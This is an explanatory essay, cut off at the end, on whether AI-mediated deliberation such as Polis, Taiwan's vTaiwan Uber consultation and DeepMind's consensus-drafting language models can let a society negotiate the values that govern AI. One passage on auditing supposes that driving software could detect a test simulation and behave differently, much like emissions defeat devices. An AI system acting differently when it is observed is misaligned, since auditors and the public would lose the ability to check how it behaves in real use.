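# Can AI-mediated deliberation let a whole society negotiate the values that govern AI?

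## Why it is hard for a whole society to negotiate values

Society-in-the-loop is a proposal for governing artificial intelligence systems that affect a whole population. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan (2017) argued in *Society-in-the-Loop* that society should set and monitor these systems' values, much as an operator oversees a single machine. He called this arrangement an algorithmic social contract, a pact among the people affected about what the systems should aim at and who should bear the burdens.

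Millions of people cannot sit down together to negotiate a pact, and the usual ways of consulting them, elections and opinion polls, mostly collect views they already hold. In recent years, researchers and some governments have tried to improve on these methods with AI-mediated deliberation, meaning public discussion where software selects, groups, summarises or drafts what participants see of one another's views. Whether such software can make it feasible for a whole society to negotiate values is still in dispute.

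### From one operator to a whole public

Rahwan starts from an older engineering idea, human-in-the-loop control, in which a person supervises an automated process and steps in when it goes wrong. This person catches errors. For example, a credit-scoring system might reject an adult because somebody mistyped the applicant's age, and a human reviewer could spot the problem from the photograph. The person is also accountable for errors, which gives somebody a reason to keep them rare.

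Both jobs depend on everyone knowing what an error is. The airline, the passengers and the pilot who watches the autopilot all want the plane to land safely, so the pilot needs no mandate to decide what the flight is for. In Rahwan's phrase, the goals are "uncontested and common". He argues that this stops being true when a system has broad effects, such as an algorithm that controls millions of cars, filters the news for millions of citizens or allocates labour across an economy. An expert can still check whether such a system does what its designers wanted, but cannot use that expertise to determine whether they wanted the right thing, because the people the system affects want different things.

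Society then has to agree on how to resolve trade-offs between values, such as security against privacy, or one definition of fairness against another. It must also decide who benefits and who bears the burdens.

Driverless cars show how the two combine. Passengers own the cars or pay for the rides, so a manufacturer has a motive to put their safety first. If it goes too far, pedestrians, who had no part in the purchase, bear more of the risk. Economists call this kind of harm to third parties a negative externality. The shift in risk is hard to measure because it may result from a long chain of causes or from code that nobody can easily read. Even if engineers knew exactly how many pedestrian deaths a given setting causes for each passenger it saves, they would still not know which setting to use.

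Governments already make choices like this. Rahwan gives the example of speed limits. Regulators could end road accidents by setting the limit to zero and banning cars, but instead they look for a balance that the public will tolerate and adjust it as they learn. A driving algorithm involves far more design choices than a speed limit, which is a single number. The public never sees most of those choices, and a system that learns from experience can drift towards a division of risk that its programmers never intended. People would therefore have to find the trade-off before they could argue about it, and return to it as the system changed.

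### What counting opinions leaves out

By 2017, researchers already had ways to find out what people value. Rahwan and his colleagues had built the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked the public about the ethical dilemmas of driverless cars, and had collected more than 30 million decisions. The survey was impressive as measurement, but no respondent had to answer another's objection or give something up to reach an agreement.

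Rahwan pointed to two bodies of work for the negotiation itself. One is computational social choice, the study of procedures that turn many individual preferences into one collective choice or divide resources fairly. A computer can run these procedures, so they work well for large numbers of people. For example, everybody ranks the options, and the procedure returns a winner.

The other is contractarian reasoning, which asks what rational people would agree to under fair conditions. Rahwan cites the philosopher Derek Leben's proposal to program cars with John Rawls's veil of ignorance, so that the car does what a rational person would choose without knowing whether he or she will be the passenger or the pedestrian. According to Leben, that person would pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. Suppose setting A exposes the passenger to a 1% chance of death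 and the pedestrian to a 9% chance, while setting B exposes each of them to a 6% chance. Over a hundred such crashes, A kills ten people on average and B kills twelve. B is still the maximin choice, because the highest risk either person faces is 6% under B and 9% under A.

Anyone who would rather minimise total deaths will reject that answer. The method's weak point as a way of governing is that somebody has to choose maximin for everyone else.

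Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, have since taken the contractarian route further. Their ideal is that everyone whom a decision affects should meet and negotiate directly, which they describe as "generally infeasible". They propose that AI systems approximate the agreement that the parties would have reached. Sometimes a cheap method will do, such as following a rule that came out of earlier bargains. Sometimes the stakes justify an expensive one, such as simulating a bargain among models of the people concerned. One way to score an arrangement $x$, they suggest, is the Nash product:

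$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

Here $\Delta u_i(x)$ is what person $i$ gains from the arrangement compared with no cooperation, and the formula multiplies the gains of all $N$ people together. Multiplying penalises lopsided deals. For two people, gains of 5 and 4 score 20, while gains of 9 and 1 score only 9 despite the larger total. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that other scores are possible, such as total benefit, so simulating a bargain also requires a value judgement that the simulated parties did not make. They think actual bargaining between people becomes crucial in new situations where many parties need a definitive agreement. A society deciding for the first time how its AI systems should weigh its members' interests looks very much like such a situation.

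A social choice procedure takes people's preferences as given, and contractarian reasoning relies on an imagined bargain. *Deliberative Negotiation* (Warren, Mansbridge et al., 2016) describes actual negotiation as a continuing interaction in which the parties share information, link issues, work on problems jointly and reach compromises that are relatively fair to both sides. It notes that the parties often discover possibilities that none of them had thought of at the start.

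Suppose that 60 of a town's 100 residents mostly ride in driverless cars and 40 mostly walk. A pollster finds that 60 want the cars to protect passengers first. A referendum turns that preference into a rule, and the 40 walkers live with the risk. If the two sides negotiate, the walkers may explain that they are most afraid at the crossings near schools, and the riders may accept a very low speed limit there in return for passenger priority on fast roads. Neither the pollster nor the drafter of the ballot had listed that option. The two sides found it because one learned what the other cared about most and they negotiated two questions together. Campaigners can argue about such things before a referendum, but voters still choose only among the options on the ballot.

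In value negotiation, people with conflicting interests settle which values take priority and who bears the burdens. Aggregation counts or ranks the opinions people already have. It can inform a negotiation, and a vote can end one, but tallying opinions does not involve any concessions.

People have negotiated over an algorithm in something like this sense. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, critics objected that the existing system might discriminate against the elderly, overlook differences in medical urgency and treat some demographic groups unfairly. Patients, advocates and experts argued through repeated rounds of public consultation. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the resulting algorithm, which weighs ten variables, but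 the process took twenty years.

### Lippmann's doubt

Kidney patients have a direct and pressing stake in kidney policy, unlike the public at large. Rahwan discusses a well-known doubt about the public raised in the 1920s by the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who wrote that public opinion "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle". No lay person can know every side of every policy question, and experts are no better off outside their own fields. A physician, for example, has no special insight into monetary policy. Lippmann gave the public the narrower role of checking the use of power from outside. To do this, it would rely on experts and journalists who disagree with one another in terms that ordinary people can follow.

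Rahwan sees a lot of merit in this but thinks Lippmann overlooked the public's second role, which is to shape moral values and norms. Experts can influence these by supplying facts but cannot dictate them, and the values must inform the standards people use to judge experts and algorithms. For example, engineers can report how a setting affects pedestrian deaths, but they have no special standing to decide how to weigh those deaths against passenger deaths.

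This answers about half of the doubt, because it gives the public authority over values. But Lippmann also denied that a public can bargain or settle, and Rahwan's account of how norms form, through the interaction of social and evolutionary forces, includes no bargaining. Lippmann preferred to leave settlements to the parties directly concerned. That can work in a strike, where an employer and a union can meet. But when software steers most of the traffic in a country, nearly everybody is directly concerned, so his remedy would still require a whole society to negotiate.

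### Four requirements

The standard account of this difficulty is the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma. He argues that a democratic consultation should have participation (as many people as possible take part), deliberation (they think the issue through and weigh reasons) and equality (each person's view counts the same), but that in familiar institutions, achieving two of these undermines the third.

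Tessler and colleagues match each failure to an institution. Mass elections offer participation and equality but little deliberation because, according to Fishkin, a voter with one vote among millions has hardly any reason to study policy. Online forums let anyone join and argue at length, but they fail on equality because access is uneven and organised interests can dominate. The Deliberative Poll, which Fishkin invented, gives a random sample of citizens balanced briefing materials and has them discuss the issue in small groups. It does well on deliberation, and on equality because everyone has the same chance of being selected, but it fails on participation because almost none of the population takes part.

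The trilemma is an observation about institutions and their costs, not a theorem. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman once proposed a national holiday on which the state would pay every citizen to deliberate in local groups. This would in principle satisfy all three requirements, but it would be very expensive. The hope is that software might satisfy them for less money.

A consultation could meet all three requirements without changing the AI system. Rahwan's loop is complete only when somebody monitors whether the system complies with what society agreed, so a fourth requirement is effect on the governed system. The outcome has to change what the system does, and people outside the company or agency that runs it have to be able to check that it has.

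Rahwan argues that auditors should test how an algorithm behaves, because reading its source code is not enough to find problems such as discrimination, which often arise from the way the algorithm interacts with data. Auditors might send sample applications to a program that matches people to jobs, or run driving software through simulated traffic to see whether it shifts risk onto pedestrians and cyclists. But driving software might detect a simulation, for instance because it contains too many ethical dilemmas, and behave differently in it. Some cars have similarly passed official emissions tests while carrying "defeat devices" that interfered with their emissions controls on the road. Rahwan therefore wants continuous monitoring in real use, some of it automated.

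The fourth requirement also constrains what people can usefully agree on. An auditor can test a limit on pedestrian injuries per million kilometres, but would struggle to test "respect for all road users". Rahwan observes that lawyers and ethicists are skilled at revealing moral hazards but often cannot state their expectations in a form engineers can use, and that even fairness has many mathematical definitions. Agreements also become outdated. Smartphones changed which intrusions on their privacy people consider acceptable, and if the public took twenty years to negotiate the terms for each algorithm, the technology would often have changed before they finished.

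### The arithmetic of a large conversation

These difficulties would matter less if people had unlimited time. In *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale*, Dahl (1984) granted that electronic communication might remove the barrier of distance but held that the limits set by time would remain. He recommended multiplying the number of messages a highly participatory process would produce by the time each one requires.

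Speaking time is the first limit on how many people can deliberate together. A two-hour meeting gives each person twelve minutes if ten people attend, but only about seven seconds if 1,000 do. Writing eases this limit because everyone can read at the same time. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. We can round this to 240 and assume each participant writes 100 words, a short paragraph.

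| Participants | Words written | Time for one person to read everything | Time for everyone to read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | about 4 minutes | about 42 minutes |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | about 7 hours | about 6,900 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 100 million | about 6,900 hours | about 6.9 billion hours |

One person could read every contribution from 1,000 participants in a long working day, but reading those from a million would take more than three years of 40-hour weeks. Each person's reading time grows in proportion to the number of participants, and the group's total reading time grows with the square of that number.

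These figures are optimistic because they assume that everyone writes once and nobody replies, whereas negotiation consists largely of replies. A group of 1,000 contains 499,500 pairs of people who might have something to settle with each other, and a group of a million contains about 500 billion. Larger groups also have more to settle. Dahl noted that larger political units tend to be more diverse and to have more lines of conflict.

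A human mediator who reads everyone's opinions and reports what the participants agree on helps less than one might expect. Tessler and colleagues write that a person could not combine twenty opinions, let alone a thousand. This seems too strong for twenty, since committee clerks regularly do something similar, but it is much more plausible for a thousand. Besides reading for seven hours, the mediator has to keep a thousand positions in mind while looking for terms that the people who hold them might accept. Drawing a random sample of 1,000 from the million brings the reading back down to seven hours, but it leaves out the other 999,000 people and so gives up participation again.

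A society-wide consultation therefore needs some way to condense what people say before participants read it, and people disagree about what software can achieve here. Supporters of Polis, a platform that groups participants by how they vote on one another's short statements, say a map of those votes can show a divided public where it agrees. Supporters of the Habermas Machine, a system of language models built by researchers at Google DeepMind, say software can draft statements that people with opposing views will jointly endorse. Critics say neither is negotiation, because people can approve the same statement without settling who gives up what.

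## The case for finding agreement by mapping votes

Polis is an open-source web application. Barry (2016) reports in *vTaiwan* that Colin Megill, one of its founders, took the idea partly from Occupy Wall Street, where protesters amplified each speaker by repeating their words in unison. Barry remembers that the people heard best were those competing to speak for everyone else. Megill and his colleagues wanted a comment system that could handle large populations and stay coherent without losing minority opinions.

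### Votes instead of replies

Ordinary forums work badly for large populations. In early 2015, the organisers of vTaiwan, a Taiwanese process for consulting the public on digital policy, used forum software called Discourse. Three volunteers moderated the posts full time, but according to Barry, only tens of people were consulted.

In *Polis* (2021), their description of the method, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, including Megill, explain that they left out reply threads because threads let individuals take a conversation off topic. On Polis, anyone who dislikes a statement can vote against it or write a better one, which other participants then vote on. Participants can't reply to each other directly, so two people can't get into a quarrel that everyone else has to scroll past.

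Audrey Tang, a Taiwanese programmer who helped to run vTaiwan and later became the country's digital minister, argues more broadly that most people, whatever their politics, agree with most of their neighbours' points on most things. On Facebook, Tang says, people spend far more energy on their disagreements. If Tang is right, a divided public already agrees on a good deal and needs a way to see it.

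In an interview published by archive.tw (2025), Tang says that Polis works by "rewarding the bridges", meaning statements that draw opposing groups together. Participants who want their statements to do well therefore have a reason to write something the other camp can accept. A headcount would do little to encourage this, because a majority can win one without persuading anyone else. The incentive in Polis could work even if Tang is too optimistic about how much neighbours agree.

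Tang's standard for success is "rough consensus", a term from the engineers who set the internet's technical standards by agreement instead of by vote. Tang explained to Frenkiel (2016), in *Civic Hacking and our Political Future*, that "rough" means coarse-grained, so people agree on the larger vision but not necessarily on the details. This is easier to reach than an agreement about who bears which burdens, since that often depends on the details.

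Polis's makers are fairly modest about what it produces. Small and colleagues describe the output as a map of opinion to feed into later processes. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) calls the platform a tool for "collective self-representation". On this view, Polis informs a negotiation that happens elsewhere.

### From votes to a map

To start a consultation, a convener writes a short prompt and can add seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Small and colleagues recommend open prompts, such as "What problems are you facing?", over leading ones. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit their own statements. Under strict moderation, a moderator must approve each new statement before others can see it. Otherwise, new statements appear immediately, and moderators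 can later remove any that are abusive or off topic.

Few people will vote on hundreds of statements, so the order matters. The software picks each participant's next statement at random, but some statements have a better chance than others. The chance is proportional to this priority:

$$\text{Priority}(c)=\left[P_a(c)\,\bigl(1-P_p(c)\bigr)\,\bigl(1+E(c)\bigr)\,\bigl(1+2^{\,3-N(c)/5}\bigr)\right]^2$$

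For a statement $c$, $P_a$ and $P_p$ are the estimated probabilities that a participant will agree with it or pass on it, and $N$ is its number of votes so far. $E$, the statement's extremity, measures how far from the centre of the opinion map a participant would be after agreeing with that statement alone. The formula therefore favours statements that are popular, that few people pass on and that help to tell participants apart. The last factor raises the priority of new statements, starting at 9 for a statement without votes and falling towards 1 as votes come in. For example, a statement without votes is about 13 times as likely to appear next as one of equal extremity that already has 100 votes, 70 of them agreeing and 10 passing.

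The votes go into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are empty because most participants never see most statements. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out participants who cast fewer than seven votes, since they would end up in the middle of the map for lack of information.

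Even so, the filled-in averages pull people with few votes towards the middle. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by $\sqrt{C/C_p}$, where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ is the number that the person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 statements out of 100 is placed twice as far from the centre as they would be otherwise. Small and colleagues call their handling of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc". They note that the scaling can overcorrect early on, because the software tends to show people the most revealing statements first.

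If a consultation has 98 statements, each participant's votes are a list of 98 numbers, or a point in a space with 98 dimensions. Nobody can picture that many dimensions, so Polis reduces them to two with principal component analysis. This technique finds the direction along which participants' votes vary most, and then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation. Plotting participants along these two directions gives a flat map on which people who voted alike tend to sit close together. In the 2015 Uber consultation, the first direction captured 22% of the variation in the votes and the second 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70% of it.

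Polis then uses k-means to find opinion groups on the map. The software places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. To save computing time, it first forms up to 100 tiny clusters and then groups those. It tries every number of groups from two to five and picks the one that best combines closeness within groups with distance between them. A new number has to score best four times in a row before the display changes, so that the groups do not flicker as votes arrive. Because the software never tries fewer than two groups, even a fairly united crowd will appear as two.

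All of this uses only votes. The software does not process language, so it worked in Traditional Chinese without any changes. It also treats two statements that say the same thing in different words as unrelated, so moderators have to spot duplicates.

Finally, Polis reports which statements distinguish each group. It estimates how likely a member of the group is to agree with a statement, divides that by the estimate for everyone else, and gives more weight to differences that are unlikely to be due to chance. If a group has no distinctive agreements, the report lists what its members distinctively reject instead. Participants can click on a group and read its statements, so they can learn what their opponents think without arguing with them.

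### A score that a majority cannot win alone

Group-informed consensus, which Small and colleagues call "group-aware consensus", is the score that turns Tang's argument into arithmetic. For each opinion group $g$, let $A_g$ be the number of members who agreed with statement $c$ and $N_g$ the number who voted on it at all. Then

$$\text{Score}(c)=\prod_{g}\frac{A_g(c)+1}{N_g(c)+2}$$

Each fraction estimates the chance that a member of that group agrees with the statement. The added 1 and 2 prevent extreme estimates when few people have voted. If nobody in a group has voted yet, the fraction is one half, and a single agree vote raises it to two thirds rather than to 1. Passes count in $N_g$ but not in $A_g$, so they lower the fraction for statements that leave people unsure.

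Take a group of 80 people and a group of 20, and let everybody vote on two statements.

| | Agree, group of 80 | Agree, group of 20 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 76 | 4 | 80% | 77/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.21 |
| Statement 2 | 56 | 14 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

An opinion poll would rank Statement 1 first because ten more people support it, but Polis ranks Statement 2 first by a wide margin because most people in both groups support it. Polis would list Statement 1 elsewhere in its report as typical of the larger group, whose members are about four times as likely as the others to agree with it.

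Like the Nash product, Polis uses multiplication, but it multiplies the shares of people who clicked "agree" rather than what they stand to gain. A taxi driver whose livelihood is at stake gets one vote on a statement, the same as a student with a passing opinion. Small and colleagues planned to let participants mark a statement as important to them, which would help Polis account for this difference.

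The score is also hard to reconcile with equality, one of Fishkin's requirements. It gives both groups equal weight whatever their size, so in the example one extra agree vote for Statement 2 raises the score nearly four times as much if it comes from the smaller group. Supporters would answer that the equal weighting is deliberate because it protects minorities from being outvoted, and that the score is only used to choose which statements deserve attention. That answer is fair as long as nobody treats the ranking as a decision.

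Scores are also hard to compare between consultations. A statement with 70% support in every group scores about 0.49 if there are two groups and about 0.17 if there are five.

### The Uber consultation of 2015

vTaiwan grew out of a political crisis. In the spring of 2014, the student-led Sunflower Movement occupied Taiwan's parliament for about three weeks in protest at a trade deal with Beijing. That December Jaclyn Tsai, the minister in charge of technology policy, went to an event held by g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of volunteer programmers, and asked them to build a platform on which the whole country could deliberate. In return, according to Barry, she offered to bind government decisions to whatever people agreed there. The government would act on each point of consensus or explain why it was not yet feasible.

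UberX, Uber's service with private cars, was a hard test. Tang recalls that its drivers had no professional licences, did not insure their passengers and paid no taxes, so they could undercut taxis. Taxi drivers surrounded the Ministry of Transport to demand that it declare the service illegal. Because Uber called itself a platform rather than a transport company, the ministries could not agree on which of them should handle it.

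The consultation ran for four weeks in the summer of 2015. Organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers through their associations and bought Facebook advertisements to reach men and women in different parts of the country. Tang says the link had to reach every side within the same hour, or the first arrivals would have found a page full of Uber drivers and left.

The consultation's original page, *UberX 自用車載客*, asked participants to begin each statement with "I feel", to put separate feelings in separate statements, and not to ask questions. It told them they didn't need to respond to other people's views. It also said the system was not for counting heads, and pointed them to a tab listing opinions shared by people on different sides.

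In *Sorting a Public*, Moats and Tseng analysed the platform's daily data and give totals of 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes. The news site Shareable reported 3,000 participants, but Small and colleagues put the number at just under 2,000, which is closer to Moats and Tseng's total.

The average participant cast about 27 votes, and so read only a few dozen sentences. With Polis, more people can take part without each person having to read more. The drawback is that about 86% of the cells in the table of votes are empty.

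Moderators removed unclear, irrelevant or repetitive statements, leaving 98. They were stricter than they would be now, because Polis did not yet have its weighted ordering and they did not want to waste people's time. The analysis included the 1,238 participants who cast at least seven votes. Only about 100 people had written any statements, so most participants only voted.

The map had two opinion groups, one for Uber and one against, which started about as far apart as they could be. Tang remembers the group against Uber refusing to negotiate with people it considered criminals, and the other group preferring Uber even on a street full of taxis.

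Nishio's *from vTaiwan How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* excerpts, in machine translation, Tang's 2016 account of what happened next. Four groups merged into two within days. The anti-Uber group, with 45% of the participants, united behind a demand that Taipei cancel Uber's company registration, and the demand had 75% support. A week later, the group had a milder statement with 87% support, which said that the ministry had a duty to act against unlicensed passenger vehicles. The pro-Uber group found that it could win 93% support by praising UberX for overturning the unwritten rule that a taxi driver must join a fleet to survive.

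That group also grew from 54% to 56% of participants, and Tang says some taxi drivers switched sides after reading the statement. They may have, but new arrivals could have caused so small a shift without anyone changing their mind. The percentages do show that the statements changed, as people kept writing new ones and the more moderate versions attracted more support.

The first statements that both groups endorsed were platitudes. Tang's examples are that laws will change with time and that passenger safety matters most. The practical ideas came in the fourth week, which is why Tang thinks a consultation needs that long. Participants proposed, for instance, that Uber drivers should display their registration prominently and that taxi drivers should be free to join several platforms. The most successful statement, with 95% support across the groups, was that the government should use Uber's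 challenge to raise the quality of taxis, so that drivers and riders would enjoy the same standard as with Uber.

Small and colleagues found that whether people agreed or split on a topic often depended on how it was worded. Members of the anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they accepted that taxi services could improve. The groups disagreed on whether Uber was regulated enough, yet both wanted fair regulation and insurance for passengers. A pollster with a fixed questionnaire could easily have asked only the divisive version of each question.

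### The meeting and the new rules

Tang and the other organisers used the statements with more than 80% support as the agenda for a live meeting on 27 August, though elsewhere Tang gives the threshold as 85% approval across groups. Tsai brought together officials from three ministries, Uber's managers and lawyer, the Taiwan Taxi fleet, the chairman of a Taipei taxi association and several academics. The ministry spoke for 15 minutes, so Tang gave Uber 15 minutes and offered Taiwan Taxi the same. Nearly 200 people watched the stream, according to the English transcript published by archive.tw, though Shareable reported 1,875 attendees.

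Tang presented six joint recommendations from the vote and said that some contradicted each other. The speakers then interpreted the results differently. Uber's manager was pleased that 80 to 90% of participants wanted new regulations, by which he meant rules suited to people who drive their own cars part time. The transport official replied that Taiwan already had a suitable licensing system and that Uber was welcome to join it. He accepted that sharing cars could reduce waste, as both groups had said, but pointed out that part-time drivers would take work from full-time ones in a market that already had too many taxis. Everyone could support "fair regulation" because the phrase did not specify who would lose income.

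Some of the progress at the meeting came from persistence. Uber claimed to provide NT$20 million of protection for passengers. One participant asked which company had issued the policy, asked again, and complained of being treated like an idiot. Tang calmed the room and moved the discussion on. Later, Uber's side said it would submit the policy to Tsai's office for review. The vote had shown that people on both sides cared about insurance, but only the participant's questions revealed that Uber could not name its insurer on the spot.

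Shareable lists further commitments. Uber would encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators. The taxi association was willing to work with Uber on terms that suited both. Taiwan Taxi offered to improve its service if it could vary its prices with demand. Tang later recalled that the transport minister answered this offer with "Okay we will do that", but the transcript contains no such promise. In the transcript, an official says that the government was already discussing a category of high-grade taxis, which suggests that at least part of the eventual compromise was under way before the meeting.

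On 23 May 2016, Shareable reports, the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. Barry lists four of them:

- Taxis would no longer have to be yellow.
- High-end taxis that customers book through an app could operate freely, as long as they did not charge less than the existing meters.
- Dispatch apps would have to show the car and driver's identity, the estimated fare and the customer rating.
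- Operators would have to report each ride to the Ministry of Finance for tax.

Tang adds that only yellow taxis could still pick people up on the street. The group also agreed that the government should support cooperatives in underserved areas, but did not agree on whether to use research subsidies or tax incentives. The first changes were due to take effect that July.

### What the software did and what people did

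Two of the four points clearly trace back to the vote. The widely supported statements that Small and colleagues reproduce include one that all transport services should collect passenger ratings and another that Uber should find a convincing answer to Taiwan's tax problem. None of the statements they reproduce is about the colour of taxis or a minimum price.

The minimum price matters most here because it makes passengers pay to protect taxi drivers from cheaper competition. Tang has since counted it among the proposals that passed the 85% bar, and a statement outside the published list may have passed. In the transcript, though, price came up because Taiwan Taxi complained that its drivers had to charge by the meter while Uber could raise its fares at busy times. This looks like ordinary bargaining between people with something to lose.

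Polis did do things that the facilitators would have struggled to do by hand. It let well over a thousand people respond to one another's ideas without a team of full-time moderators, and it showed them, while they were still writing, which ideas appealed to both sides. It also gave Tang an agenda that neither Uber nor the taxi companies had written. Tang describes presenting such results to companies as a norm the public had already set, and asking why they did not commit to it. A facilitator who has a map of the vote can ask this with more authority than one who has only talked to the parties.

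People did the rest of the work. Organisers recruited both sides, moderators removed half the statements, and somebody set the percentage a statement needed to get on the agenda. Facilitators got the parties to make commitments in front of a live audience, and Tang says the parties felt bound by them. Civil servants turned the result into rules. Above all, Tsai had promised that the government would respond, which gave everyone a reason to take part.

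vTaiwan's own history offers a rough way to separate the two. Its first consultation, on rules for closely held companies, began on 1 February 2015 and led to a law on 1 May. It used Discourse, with about 200 suggestions and 20 people contributing face to face. So human facilitation and a willing government could already change the law without Polis. Barry reports that participation grew a hundredfold after vTaiwan adopted the software, which also allowed it to take on more complicated issues. On this evidence, Polis widened the circle of people who set the agenda, and it is harder to say whether it made agreement more likely once the parties sat down.

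### How much weight the case can bear

Even so, a public that was split almost evenly over a live conflict, with jobs at stake, wrote statements in four weeks that large majorities of both sides endorsed. Officials and companies then had to answer those statements in public, and within a year the government had changed some of the rules. Supporters have strong grounds to infer that if such agreement can exist unnoticed in a dispute this bitter, it probably exists in others. A society that can find it with little effort can save its negotiating time for the points that really divide it. For this argument, Polis only has to reduce the amount left to negotiate, not conduct the negotiation itself.

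The case is weaker evidence of what caused the agreement. Nobody ran a similar consultation in Taiwan on the same question without Polis, so we cannot tell how much of the agreement an ordinary survey followed by the same meeting would have found. Participants chose to take part, and nobody tested whether non-participants would have endorsed the same statements. Much of the story also comes from Tang and Polis's makers, who had good reason to present it favorably. Moats and Tseng, who had no such stake, found more nuanced positions in the comments than the two opinion groups reflect.

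The choice of issue may have helped too. Tang told the August meeting that vTaiwan took up only topics where most of the people concerned were online. Uber's customers and drivers all use smartphones, but many people affected by an automated system never use it.

Tang reads the outcome as a gain for everyone, in which Uber became a legal taxi company because social norms demanded it and nobody forced it to, but the dispute continued for years after the consultation. *Uber Says Taiwan Should Let the People Decide Whether It Can Stay* (Toh, 2016) reported that in November 2016, more than a year after the consultation, Uber was urging Taiwan's president to hold a public hearing. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber protests legal battle in Taiwan, as government ponders app removal*, a highways spokesman complained that the company had not done what it said it would. Uber suspended its service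 in February 2017, according to FPRI's *Uber’s Taiwan Trauma* (2017). It later came back using rental cars, but in 2019, four years after both camps had endorsed fair regulation, they were still fighting over how to share the market. That April, about 5,000 Uber drivers protested against a rule that would make such cars charge by the hour or day and return to the garage between trips. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2019) argued that the rule's unstated purpose was to shut Uber out and protect the taxi fleets.

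## The case for language models that draft shared statements

Both camps in the Uber consultation endorsed fair regulation, but their votes on Polis could not show what each person meant by it or why they wanted it. A taxi driver who wanted Uber drivers to pay for the same licences and a passenger who wanted insurance could have cast the same vote.

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker, Christopher Summerfield and their colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, want deliberation to include participants' reasons again. In their 2026 paper, they credit Polis with letting far more people take part, but argue that a discussion made up of separate statements and votes may miss the reasoning people need to find agreement. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write prose on demand, can take in a paragraph from every participant and draft a statement meant to accommodate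 them all. The participants then say whether they endorse it.

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) give an example from the first version of their system. Three people wrote about whether to lower the speed limit. One was happy with the higher limits but wanted lower, better enforced ones in built-up areas. Another wanted lower limits to reduce pollution, fuel use and deaths. The third was mostly content and liked the existing reductions near schools and parks. The model drafted a statement that the current limits were appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter where there are many pedestrians, particularly near schools, and that people should be taught how driving fast affects fuel efficiency and pollution.

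The draft combines one person's wish for enforcement with another's concern for schools. On Polis, a participant would have had to think of this combination and write it down. None of the three had suggested teaching people about fuel and pollution. The model seems to have derived that idea from the second person's reasons. That person had asked for lower limits but got an information campaign, so the people the draft is meant to represent still need to approve it.

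### Scoring drafts by predicted agreement

Bakker and colleagues built this version from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns from data). They wrote 152 questions, mostly about British public policy, used Chinchilla to generate thousands more in the same style, and removed any that seemed likely to draw extremist or discriminatory answers. In total, 3,211 UK residents in small groups wrote opinions on these questions, then rated the model's drafts on two seven-point scales, one for quality and one for how much they agreed.

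The researchers fine-tuned the drafting model by training it further on drafts that people had rated highly for quality. They ignored agreement at this stage so that the model would keep producing drafts with different positions. They used the agreement ratings to train a second model, a reward model, which takes the question, one person's opinion and a draft, and scores how much that person is likely to agree with the draft. Then they collected ratings of the improved drafts and trained both models again.

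For each new question, the drafting model wrote 16 drafts and the reward model scored every draft for every member of the group. A social welfare function, a formula that turns individual scores into one score for the group, then picked the winner. Bakker and colleagues used a family of these formulas:

$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\dots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

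Here $u_i$ is the predicted agreement of person $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the formula gives to the least satisfied members. At $\alpha=0$ it gives the plain average, which the researchers call utilitarian. As $\alpha$ grows, low scores matter more, until only the lowest counts. This limit, which they call Rawlsian, is the maximin rule that Leben proposed for driverless cars. At $\alpha=1$ the formula becomes the geometric mean, which ranks drafts by the product of their scores, much like the Nash product.

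Suppose the reward model predicts these scores for a group of five:

| | Predicted agreement | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 7, 7, 7, 2, 2 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 2 |
| Draft 2 | 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4 |

Draft 1 has the higher average, although three people love it and two oppose it. Draft 2, which no one loves or rejects, scores higher under the other two formulas.

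When Bakker and colleagues tried all three formulas on real groups, they found no reliable difference in either the average rating or the rating of the most dissatisfied member. They think this is partly because the drafts with the best average already appealed to the strongest dissenters. Another reason may be that 16 drafts written by the same model from the same opinions are too similar for the choice of formula to matter much.

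The drafts did fairly well. About half of the questions divided the group that discussed them. In 41% of those discussions, every member at least somewhat agreed with at least one of the system's drafts. Participants also preferred their favourite draft to their favourite opinion by another member 65% of the time, although members wrote those opinions to state their own views, not to find agreement.

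The researchers also ran a more revealing test of whether the model used what people had written or just produced agreeable prose. They left out the opinions of one or two members of a group, without telling the group, and then asked everyone to rate the draft. Members whose opinions were left out rated its quality about as highly as the others did, but agreed with it less, by about half a point on the seven-point scale. That gap in agreement would not have appeared if the model had only written polished platitudes.

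### From scores to an election

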